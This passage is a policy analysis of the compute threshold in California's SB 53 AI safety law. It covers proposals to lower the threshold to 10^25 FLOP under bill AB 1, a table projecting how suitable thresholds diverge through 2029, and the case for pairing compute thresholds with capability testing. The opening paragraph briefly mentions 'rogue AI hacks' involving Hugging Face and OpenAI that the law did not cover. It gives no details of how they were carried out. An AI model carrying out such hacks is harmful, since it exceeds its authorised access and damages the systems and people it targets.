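Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has urged a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish says the existing threshold left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

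AB 1, a bill introduced in California on December 7, would make this change. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, stronger enforcement and outside evaluators working inside the companies.

A lower threshold would cover many more models, perhaps 77 instead of 24 today by Kumar and Manning's medians. The burden on companies would grow less than the model count, because SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and one safety framework can cover all of a company's models. The EU Act has no revenue test, so a growing count is a bigger problem there.

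### Why the proposals conflict

People who want to raise the threshold are mostly trying to keep the rules focused on the few most advanced developers, which requires raising it as frontier compute grows. Others want to lower it to cover every model above a certain level of danger, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level.

| End of | A tenth of the largest run (FLOP) | Equal to 10^26 in December 2026, if algorithms improve 3x a year | The same at 6x a year |
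|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5×10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 2×10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 2028 | 8×10^26 | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 |
| 2029 | 2.4×10^27 | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |

By the end of 2029, the thresholds suited to the two aims would differ by a factor of at least 600. This may overstate the gap somewhat, because some algorithmic gains appear only in large models. Today, though, a lower threshold in California would serve both aims better. A tenth of the largest known run is 5×10^25 FLOP, half of SB 53's current threshold.

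Testing capabilities directly would avoid the conflict and also address the problem that compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI points out that distillation, synthetic data and reward models (which score a model's answers during training) can improve a model substantially, but existing rules often don't count the compute they use. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. The recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released in November would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

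The drawback is that developers can't test a model before it exists, though they can calculate a planned run's compute before it starts. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favor rules that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether the law covers them. Compute does well on simplicity and early notice, but Anthropic's disclosure showed how badly outsiders can misjudge it.

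Combining a low compute threshold with capability tests therefore looks better than using either alone. Developers whose models exceed the threshold would have to test them, and the results would determine the stricter duties. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.
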